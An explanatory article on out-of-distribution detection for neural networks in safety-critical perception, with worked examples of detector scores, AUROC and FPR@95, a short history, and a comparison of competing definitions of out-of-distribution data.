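# Out-of-distribution detection for deep neural networks: what the term means and why it is used for safety monitoring

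## What an out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that a larger system can avoid acting on the model's outputs for those inputs. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks that classify images or find objects in them, and its main intended use is safety. For example, a car or aircraft that uses a network to steer from camera images needs a way to detect images unlike any in the training data.

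For example, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in pictures taken on landing approach in clear daylight, then tested it on pictures with added fog, blur and noise. The network outputs a box around the runway's predicted position and a confidence score. It can also produce a box and a score for a foggy picture, but the box may be in the wrong place.

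### Training and the assumption behind it

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label y from a fixed list. In supervised training, engineers run the network on labelled examples and adjust its weights step by step until its answers come close to the labels. An object detector such as the runway network learns in the same way, except that its answer includes a position. The weights and the list of labels usually stay fixed after training, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs can only label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog.

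A network that fits its training examples is expected to do well on new ones, usually on the assumption that both come from the same probability distribution. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines a supervised dataset as a set of pairs (x, y), each drawn independently from one distribution p(x, y), which it describes as "unknown (and unknowable)". This is the training distribution, and only a sample from it is available. The pairs are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that one draw carries no information about the next and that every pair comes from the same p.

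Engineers rely on this assumption when they test a network. Before training, they set aside part of the data, called the held-out test split, and later count the network's errors on it. If every draw comes from one distribution, the error rate on the test split is a fair estimate of the error rate on later inputs. But as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out, the same assumption implies that future inputs will follow the training distribution. In practice, "in-distribution" (ID) mostly means similar to the test split.

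Splitting a single dataset into independent parts takes some care. Dario and colleagues divided their development images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation (checks during development). Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put images very similar to the training images into the validation set.

In operation, nothing ensures that inputs resemble the training data. The weather changes, lenses age, and an airline flies to airports that were not in the training images. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) called this reliance on similar data an "extremely brittle implicit contract", because machine-learning systems are guaranteed to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rare in practice.

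Neural networks do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. Their confidence scores do not reliably show the difference, since a wrong answer can get a high score. The argument for monitoring is that a detector should therefore check the inputs and withhold the network's answer when an input is too unfamiliar. This argument depends on the first two claims, which are empirical, and on a third empirical claim that unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers coincide often enough for the detector to be useful.

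### A score, a threshold and a response

An OOD detector is a function s that gives each input a number, here taken to be higher for more abnormal inputs, together with a threshold τ. Writing f for the network, the combined system m behaves as follows:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \end{cases}$$

Engineers commonly set τ using only in-distribution data, because they do not yet have the out-of-distribution inputs the model will encounter in use. Lowering τ catches more of those inputs but also rejects more ordinary images.

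A detector placed before the network computes its score from the picture alone, for instance from its overall brightness. One placed inside the network uses the activations of the hidden layers, and one placed after it uses the output, such as the confidence score. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) adds a further option, comparing the network's answer with data from another sensor, such as a laser scanner or a second camera.

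What a detector can catch depends partly on where it is placed. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a stand-alone filter in front of the network works with any network, can be added to an existing one, and saves the computation on whatever it rejects. However, it has no information about where that particular network tends to go wrong. Two networks trained on the same images can learn different features and so fail on different inputs, but the filter would reject the same inputs for both.

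A detector on its own makes nothing safer. It has to be part of a runtime monitor, a component that watches a system in operation and rejects or overrides unsafe outputs, and the monitor needs something to do after a rejection. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring stop at raising a flag. The responses they do find each have a drawback:

- Handing control back to a human driver is, along with emergency braking, a frequent default for complex systems that rely on vision, and it can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction.
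- Switching to a simpler controller works only if someone can build one that does not need the network's reading of the scene, which is hard when the task depends on vision.
- A backup sensor can replace a failed camera but cannot help where both sensors pick up the same unfamiliar object.
- Emergency braking suits a slow vehicle better than a car on a motorway.

The usefulness of a rejection depends a good deal on when it happens. The runway network of Dario and colleagues has to work at distances from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08 (about 150 metres). If the detector rejects an input at the far end of that range, pilots have time to take over, but at the near end they have almost none.

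### Fog, and a road that looks like a runway

Researchers usually sort departures from the training distribution into two kinds. In one, called covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct label is still one the network was trained to predict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines this formally as a change in the input density p(x) while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, fog over a runway changes the pixels in an image but not the correct bounding box for the runway. Covariate shift can also come from faulty hardware, such as a camera that starts to blur, or from sampling bias, when some conditions were too expensive or dangerous to photograph for the training set.

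In a semantic shift, the content of the input changes, typically because it belongs to a class for which the network has no label. For example, an aerial photo taken at noon of a straight, pale road with markings down the middle may be as sharp and bright as any training image. A runway detector that was not trained to distinguish such roads from runways may well draw a box around the road with high confidence. The detector could still be correct by drawing no box, whereas a cat-and-dog classifier shown an aeroplane has no correct label to choose.

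Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known classes that look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures were taken in summer. Dario and colleagues use "semantic shift" for all of these, which is the sense used here. Under either definition, the distinction matters in practice. Haze-removal software or another sensor may make a foggy picture usable, but cleaning up the picture of the road doesn't change what it shows.

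### Two ways to grade a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 ordinary daylight pictures and 4 foggy ones. Eighteen of the daylight pictures score below 0.2, one scores 0.4, and one, perhaps taken facing a low sun, scores 0.7. The foggy pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more abnormal than a random ID input. Pairing each of the 20 daylight pictures with each of the 4 foggy ones gives 80 pairs. The foggy pictures with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all 20 daylight pictures, the one at 0.5 scores higher than 19, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than 18. The foggy picture therefore scores higher in 77 of the 80 pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

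FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here, that means accepting 19 of the 20 daylight pictures, and the lowest threshold that does so is 0.4. One of the four foggy pictures, the one at 0.3, is also accepted, so FPR@95 is 25%. The name "false positive rate" fits only if ID inputs count as the positives. Ferreira and colleagues instead count the invalid inputs as positives and report the share of them caught at the same setting, which here is 75%.

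A detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still fail to flag a quarter of foggy inputs at a particular threshold, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose.

Neither measure depends on how often out-of-distribution inputs occur, which matters a great deal in operation. If one picture in a thousand is foggy, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures raises about 50 false alarms for each foggy picture. At an FPR@95 of 25%, it also misses one foggy picture in four.

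### From novelty detection to deep learning

The idea that a classifier might decline to answer is much older than deep learning. Hendrickx and colleagues trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, and distinguish two reasons for declining. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer even for inputs similar to its training data, for instance because classes overlap. The second is novelty, where the input is too far from anything in the training set.

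In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error in industrial neural networks and tested a way to measure novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. According to *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Bishop first proposed using generative models, which estimate the probability of the input itself, for what is now called OOD detection. An input counts as novel if its log-likelihood falls below a threshold. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), Roberts and Tarassenko fitted a mixture of bell-shaped densities to "normal" states and used it to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings. Statistical novelty detection suited problems where normal data were plentiful and examples of the fault were scarce.

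Amodei and colleagues brought the problem into AI safety in 2016. They gave the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy ones but is often still highly confident. They wanted a system that often performs well on a new distribution and also "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

Later that year, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave deep learning a concrete version of the second demand. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But this probability still tended to be lower on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than on in-distribution ones, by enough to serve as a detection score. Later experiments followed their setup, in which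 the test split of one dataset supplies the in-distribution inputs and other datasets, or noise, supply the OOD inputs. Salehi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting OOD inputs and predicting the classifier's errors as separate problems, though they used the same score for both.

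### Neighbouring tasks

Anomaly detection is similar to OOD detection and shares many of its methods. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by the task the detector is part of. An anomaly detector treats everything normal as one group, like a factory camera that only has to spot defective parts. An OOD detector works beside a classifier that must still sort ordinary inputs into their classes, and it should not make that sorting worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that an anomaly may be a rare draw from the training distribution, such as a runway with an unusual surface, and does not necessarily mean that the distribution has changed.

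Engineers can also address the same problem by training the network to generalize better, so that it finds the runway in the foggy picture instead of rejecting the picture. For example, they can add foggy pictures to the training set. Yang and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which networks should generalize across covariate shifts and detectors should catch semantic shifts, where the network has no right answer to give. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where designers may want the model to answer only for inputs that closely match its training data. The two aims can conflict, because if a network already reads foggy pictures correctly, a detector that rejects them all discards correct answers without preventing any errors.

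## Competing definitions of out-of-distribution data

Researchers do not share a definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, so a foggy picture of a runway may count as OOD under one definition but not another. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports "little consensus on the formal definition" of OOD examples, despite agreement that detecting them matters.

At least five definitions are in use. An input may count as OOD because it comes from a different source than the training data, because it lies outside the region those data cover, because its probability density is low, because its correct label is not among those the network can assign, or because anything about the data has changed, even the weather in an image. The choice of definition affects more than how foggy images are classified. Under one definition, nearly every ordinary test image is OOD,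 while under another, the number 1,000 is in-distribution for a bell curve centred on zero.

### A different source

The most literal definition starts from two distributions, the training distribution p_in and some other distribution p_out. An input is OOD if it came from p_out. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, work with this definition, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a statistical test on a single input x:

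$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_A: x \sim Q, \quad Q \in \mathcal{Q}$$

Here P is the training distribution of the inputs, and 𝒬 is a family of alternatives that does not include P.

In this sense, whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, which the input itself may not reveal. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, half of them in-distribution and half OOD. In-distribution inputs come from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. A detector that receives the number 1.3 cannot determine for certain which curve produced it, because both often produce such numbers. It will make the fewest errors on average if it chooses the curve that is higher at that point.

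The curves cross at 1, so the detector with the fewest errors rejects everything above 1. It wrongly rejects 16% of in-distribution inputs, since that share of N(0,1) lies above 1, and by symmetry it wrongly accepts 16% of OOD inputs. Its AUROC is 0.92. Raising the threshold to about 1.64 makes the detector accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, but it then also accepts 36% of OOD inputs.

No detector can beat this AUROC, even with a larger network or more training data, because the calculation assumes exact knowledge of both curves. Using more inputs from the same source would help. The average of 16 independent numbers from one curve varies only a quarter as much as a single number, so a cut at 1 picks the wrong curve about 3 times in 100,000. A detector may therefore easily establish that a batch of pictures from one camera comes from a new distribution, but be unable to establish this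 for any single picture.

The answer for a single input also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If α is their share of all inputs, Zhang and Wischik give the probability that x is one of them as

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha \, LR(x)}}, \qquad LR(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

For the two bell curves, LR(x) is e^(2x−2), which is about 7.4 at x = 2, the centre of the OOD curve. An input at that point has an 88% probability of being OOD if half of all inputs are OOD, but only a 0.7% probability if one in a thousand is.

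The definition sets no minimum size for the difference. N(0.01,1) is a different distribution from N(0,1), although no detector could separate them with an AUROC above about 0.503. The definition also doesn't specify what the training distribution is. Dario and colleagues, for example, used 22 runways for training and 5 for validation. The validation pictures come from the training distribution if all 27 runways are random picks from the world's runways, but not if the training distribution consists of pictures of the 22 training runways. It is impossible to tell from the pictures which description is right.

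### Outside the region the training data cover

A second approach avoids naming an alternative source. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce, and x is OOD when

$$x \notin \operatorname{supp}(p_{\text{in}})$$

If out-of-distribution means outside the support of the training distribution, every input is either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. But the normal distribution N(0,1) can produce any real number, so its support is the whole number line and even 1,000 is in-distribution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out the same problem with images, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to a set of photographs gives every possible picture a density above zero.

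In any case, engineers have only a finite sample, and have to guess the region from it. One candidate is the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\operatorname{Hull}(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \Big\{ \sum_i \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0, \; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}$$

Many researchers call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside, and they expect a network to do worse when it extrapolates. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this boundary is useless for images, because ordinary test images also fall outside the hull.

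A new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data exactly when it is more extreme than every training example in some direction. In two dimensions, most new points lie inside the hull. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point with 3,072 coordinates. With so many directions available, nearly every new picture is more extreme than all the training examples in at least one of them, so it lies outside the hull.

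Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones behaves as follows:

$$p\big(x \in \operatorname{Hull}(X)\big) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > d^{-1}2^{d/2} \\ 0 & \text{if } N < d^{-1}2^{d/2} \end{cases}$$

At d = 100, the boundary between the two cases is about 11 trillion examples. The theorem describes a limit, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how quickly the requirement grows.

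The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Photographs may lie on a thin, curved surface that takes far fewer numbers to describe than the full space of possible pictures, but the flat space containing that surface can still have many dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data from a single curve winding through many dimensions, where one number is enough to locate a point. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the flat space containing the curve.

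They then tested three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs of objects and animals) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs). Using only a patch from the centre of each image, they measured the share of test images that lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as the patch grew, and became negligible long before the patch covered the whole image.

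Replacing pixels with a network's internal features did not help either. A network trained on ImageNet describes each picture by 512 numbers. Using 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 92% of CIFAR test images were inside the hull, but this fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to none with 30. For ImageNet test images, the shares were 90%, 26% and 1%.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution. Balestriero and colleagues infer that networks already in use are extrapolating, often with excellent results, and that falling outside the convex hull of the training data therefore predicts little about performance.

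Later work qualifies this result but still does not support using the hull as a boundary. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) confirms that CIFAR-10 test images are outside the training hull but finds them fairly close to it, with the extent of extrapolation about 27% of the hull's diameter. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) studied the last hidden layer of typical networks and found most test samples inside the hull there. This contrasts with the feature results of Balestriero and colleagues, so hull membership evidently depends on the network and on which of its internal values are used. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples tracks accuracy better than hull membership does.

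Defining out-of-distribution data as inputs far from the training data seems more sensible than defining it as inputs outside the training data's convex hull. The hull contains every blend of two training photographs, including an equal mixture of a frog and a truck that resembles nothing in the training set. But a definition based on distance requires a distance measure and a cut-off, and the training data don't determine either.

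The right answer can also be knowable for an input far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an artificial example with a function of two coordinates, x and y, that depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u grows by 2π. The training points cover u from 1 to 4.84, about 61% of one period. A symbolic method was not told about the repetition, but the formula it inferred from these points implied it. For 56.3% of the distant test points, u is a whole number of periods away from a value in the training range, and the formula's error on those points was about 10⁻¹⁶. A detector based on distance rejected them along with the other 43.7%. But an ensemble of six networks trained on the same data failed about equally on both groups, so for that ensemble the rejections were correct. Whether a distant input is a problem therefore depends on the model (see "Detecting unfamiliar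 inputs versus detecting errors").

### Low probability density

Support allows only two answers, in or out. A graded alternative calls x OOD when the training density there is below some level λ:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) \le \lambda$$

Bishop (1994) sets a threshold on log-likelihood and treats inputs that fall below it as out-of-distribution. This is appealing because unusual inputs ought to be improbable. If the training data follow N(0,1), for example, the number 1,000 counts as out-of-distribution because its density is tiny. Le Lan and Dinh show that the definition has a basic defect even when the density is known perfectly, because the ranking of inputs by density depends on how engineers record them.

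Suppose engineers summarize each picture by its average brightness x, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that brighter pictures are more common, with density p(x) = 2x. A dark picture with x = 0.2 has density 0.4, and a bright one with x = 0.8 has density 1.6. The dark picture looks more abnormal because its density is lower.

Now suppose the camera software stores the cube of the brightness, z = x³. This loses no information, since the cube root of z is x. The density of z is 2x divided by the slope of the cube, 3x², or 2/(3x). The dark picture now has density 3.3 and the bright one 0.83, so the bright picture looks more abnormal. If the software stored the square instead, every picture would have density 1 and none would look abnormal.

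Density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume when there are many coordinates. Cubing squeezes the dark values together, which raises their density, and spreads the bright values apart. For any smooth, reversible change of encoding f, the rule is

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det J_f(x)\right|}, \qquad z = f(x)$$

The denominator, the size of the Jacobian determinant, measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

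Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input counts as out-of-distribution should not change under any continuous, reversible re-encoding, because the picture still shows the same thing. They prove that density violates this principle, since for essentially any ranking of the inputs, there is a re-encoding under which density reproduces that ranking. Fixing the overall shape of the distribution in advance, for example as a standard bell curve in several dimensions, does not solve the problem, because a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input while leaving that shape unchanged.

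They also built an example in ordinary colour values. Almost all the pixels are shades of near-black, and about one in a thousand is white. A person would find the white pixels odd. But the white pixels occupy a region of colour space a thousand times smaller than the near-black ones, so the two groups have the same density. A density threshold flags a particular dark grey that is hard to see, and neither of the two groups.

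Le Lan and Dinh largely accept the objection that nobody chooses an encoding to fool a detector, but they reply that the standard encoding isn't chosen to suit a detector either. Camera makers tune their sensors for other purposes, and software adjusts the contrast or shrinks the image before a network receives it.

A more important limit is that their argument assumes the training density is above zero everywhere. If OOD inputs had a density of exactly zero, no re-encoding could raise it, and the definitions based on density and support would agree. They doubt that real datasets separate so cleanly.

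Density can also mislead when the encoding stays fixed. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but samples practically never fall there. If zero stood for mid-grey, a plain grey picture would have the highest density of any picture, yet the distribution would in effect never produce one. For this reason, Zhang and Wischik warn against confusing a lack of samples with low density.

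### Why the ratio of two densities matters

Comparing p_in with the density of whatever else might have produced the input fixes both problems. For the two bell curves, N(0,1) for training data and N(2,1) for OOD data, the inputs 2 and −2 have the same in-distribution density. But 2 is about 7 times more likely under the OOD curve, and −2 is about 400 times more likely under the training curve. A detector that rejects low-density inputs rejects both tails of the training curve, and its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a detector that uses the ratio of the two densities.

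Detection can fail much more badly when OOD inputs cluster where the training density is highest. Zhang and Wischik show this by keeping N(0,1) as the training distribution and drawing OOD inputs from N(0,ε²), a much narrower distribution with the same mean. A detector that flags low-density inputs then tends to score OOD inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones. At ε = 0.1, its AUROC is about 0.06, while guessing would give 0.5. A detector based on both distributions would instead reject numbers close to zero, for an AUROC of about 0.94.

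This may explain a well-known result from Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained density models on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. The models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house numbers lie inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average and less variation. Zhang and Wischik regard the result as expected behaviour rather than a fault of deep learning.

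By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that rejects inputs when the ratio LR(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds a threshold wrongly accepts the fewest OOD inputs of any test that wrongly rejects the same share of in-distribution inputs. This holds for every such share, so scoring by the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. The ratio also does not depend on how inputs are encoded, because re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. In the brightness example, if OOD pictures were spread evenly over x, the dark picture would have a ratio of 2.5 and the bright one 0.625, whether the software stored x or its cube.

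Dice can illustrate the same argument without densities. The LessWrong forum post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* defines an OOD data point as one that "does not come from the distribution you had in mind", and distinguishes this from an improbable one. Any particular sequence of six throws of a fair die has a probability of 1 in 46,656, so six sixes are no less probable than 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 2. Six sixes are suspicious because a loaded die would produce them far more often. Someone who had never heard of loaded dice would not have this reason to single them out.

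Using the ratio requires specifying p_out, even though it is the distribution of inputs nobody expected. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result that no test can beat chance at distinguishing a given distribution from a completely unspecified alternative. For any detector, the alternative might consist only of inputs that the detector accepts.

Every working detector therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not, about what OOD data look like. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that using density alone amounts to assuming that OOD data are spread evenly over all possible inputs. What counts as "evenly" depends on how the inputs are encoded, which is the coordinate problem again. Zhang and Wischik list more deliberate stand-ins for OOD data, such as a large collection of miscellaneous photographs, or a distribution that favours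 pictures a computer can compress into a small file. They leave open how to choose a stand-in that works against many kinds of OOD data.

### A label outside the known classes

In image classification, most researchers avoid modelling p_out and define OOD by the correct label. If 𝒴_ID is the list of classes the network can output, an input with true label y is OOD when

$$y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$$

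One definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data counts semantic shift and ignores covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) treats inputs as in-distribution unless there is semantic shift, and excludes changes in lighting or style because the classifier should handle them. Ahmed and Courville (2020) defend a similar position in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*. They question the habit of treating any other dataset as OOD and argue that the distinctions of practical interest are semantic ones within a specified context.

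This definition is useful because it applies to a single input, gives the same result however the input is encoded, and identifies cases in which none of the network's possible answers is correct. Applying it requires the true label, which is usually known for a test set.

If the labels define what is in-distribution, an image's status depends heavily on how specific they are. For a network that sorts dogs from cats, a photograph of an unfamiliar breed of dog is in-distribution because "dog" is one of the labels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls the same photograph OOD if the breed was missing from the training set. If the labels are breeds, a photograph of a dog can be OOD under the label-based definition too. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, treats dalmatians as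 in-distribution and Great Pyrenees, another breed of dog, as OOD.

Written as formulas, the label-based definitions also disagree with each other:

- Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), a difference in the distribution of labels between training and test data. Taken literally, a test set with more cats than the training set qualifies even if no new class appears.
- *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, requires the training and test labels to have nothing in common. A stream of known classes with an occasional new one does not qualify as a whole, though its new part does.
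- Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as a change in P(Y|X), the label given the input. This would include a change in the labelling rules that left every picture and every class name as it was.

The definition is often hard to apply outside classification. A runway detector, for example, outputs the position of a box, and there is no list of positions for an input to fall outside. Zhang and Wischik argue more broadly that nobody can define "semantics" rigorously. They would reverse the definition, so that a dataset's semantics are whatever features the alternative distribution lacks.

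### Any change at all

The widest definition counts every difference between the training and test conditions, in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) \ne P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$$

This is the different-source definition applied to inputs and labels together. Tamang and colleagues use it, as do Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*. Tian and colleagues count three kinds of data as OOD when the training data is CIFAR-10: pictures of new classes in a similar style (the dataset CIFAR-100), corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 pictures with their labels intact, and the house numbers of SVHN, which differ in both classes and style. Under this definition, a runway in fog is OOD, and so is the same runway under slightly thinner cloud if the training pictures never included such cloud.

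The trouble is that many changes come in degrees. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose test images they made steadily brighter:

| Brightness factor | Share of images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

Definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) data disagree about when a brightened image of a dog becomes OOD. If any change counts, the image is OOD as soon as the brightness factor differs from 1, even at 1.01. Brightening never makes it OOD if only new labels count, because the image still shows a dog. Even that is not quite certain, since Guérin and colleagues wonder whether one of their most washed-out dog images should keep its label.

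Neither extreme gives a useful boundary. At factor 2 the network makes about three times as many errors as on the originals, which is a reason to worry. But it still classifies four out of five pictures correctly, and a detector that rejected all of these pictures would discard those correct answers too. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the general point that the amount of "out-of-distributioness" in an image is inherently hard to define.

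Guérin and colleagues propose an unambiguous rule, by which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on the set falls below a threshold fixed in advance. In their series, OOD begins at factor 2 with a threshold of 0.9, at factor 3 with 0.8, and at factor 4 with 0.5. They acknowledge that this changes what is being defined. The rule applies to a set of images and one particular network, and it cannot determine whether a single image is OOD.

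### How benchmarks settle the matter

Researchers who build a benchmark must decide which data counts as OOD, because they have to label each test image by whether the detector should reject it. They follow the convention that spread from Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, which treats the test split as in-distribution and another dataset as OOD. Guérin and colleagues describe the in-distribution boundary as "fuzzy" and the use of the test split as a way around this problem. They cite the convex-hull result to argue that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution.

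Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, try to put a formal definition underneath the convention. They write that they could find none in earlier work, including the theoretical papers. Under theirs, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if for every δ between 0 and 1 there is a region R of inputs and labels such that

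$$\iint_R p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy > \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \iint_R p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy < \varepsilon \;\; \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

A probability smaller than every positive number is zero, so the definition requires a region that holds nearly all of the OOD data and where training data never fall. The paper's example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier, because the training distribution never produces a car together with its label.

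Yang and colleagues, in the earlier survey, start from something much weaker. For them, OOD detection aims to find test samples from a distribution different from the training distribution, and any difference would satisfy those words. They then narrow the usual aim to semantic shift. The two papers share an author, and in practice both sort images by label, but their general definitions do not agree with each other or with that practice:

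| Test data | Different distribution (Yang and colleagues) | Zero-overlap formula (Zhang and colleagues) | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from N(2,1), trained on N(0,1) | OOD | not OOD | does not apply |
| Blurred dogs, trained on sharp dogs | OOD | OOD if training data are never blurred | not OOD |
| Cars, trained on animals | OOD | OOD | OOD |

The first row shows how strict the zero-overlap formula is. Bell curves overlap everywhere, so even N(1000,1) would not count as OOD relative to N(0,1). In the second row, Zhang and colleagues depart from their own formula by counting a blurry dog as in-distribution because its label is on the list, however improbable the blur may be under the training distribution. They also write that a model certainly cannot make a prediction for inputs of arbitrarily small training density. This is hard to accept given the brightness series, in which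 the network correctly classified 80% of the factor-2 images, although very few training pictures can have looked like them.

When labels define what counts as OOD, building a benchmark means choosing datasets and cleaning them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues used six other datasets as OOD, including CIFAR-100, handwritten digits, house numbers and pictures of textures. They removed 1,203 images from one dataset and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with CIFAR. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, they used CIFAR-10 as OOD in place of CIFAR-100.

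They also divide the OOD datasets into "near" and "far". For CIFAR, they base the division on what the images show. This would be ambiguous for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they instead group its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors perform on them. For ImageNet, "near" therefore means little more than "difficult for current detectors". *COOkeD* uses "near" for datasets that differ from the training data only in their classes, not in style.

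Taking the OOD images from another dataset creates a further problem, because two datasets usually differ in cameras, cropping and image quality as well as in content. According to the 2025 benchmark with the dalmatians, using separate datasets can introduce unintended covariate shift, and detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. A detector might therefore score well at detecting new classes when it is actually responding to a difference in image quality. The benchmark avoids this by dividing a single dataset, ImageNet, into known and unknown classes.

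Conventions for altered images contradict each other. In their "full-spectrum" tests, Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, so a detector loses points for rejecting them. Guérin and colleagues, following earlier work on covariate shift, count CIFAR-10 images brightened by a factor of 3 as OOD and reward a detector for rejecting them. A detector that is highly sensitive to brightness would score poorly in the full-spectrum tests but well in Guérin and colleagues' experiments, and its two AUROC figures would measure different things under the same name.

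### Attempts to repair the term

Farquhar and Gal (2022, *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*) think the ambiguity of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is risky as well as confusing, because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only in limited cases. They criticize the standard definition of OOD data as data from a different distribution, and replace it with four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. A brightened test set would presumably be a transformed distribution. They ask researchers to state which shifts their work covers, and provide a template for doing so.

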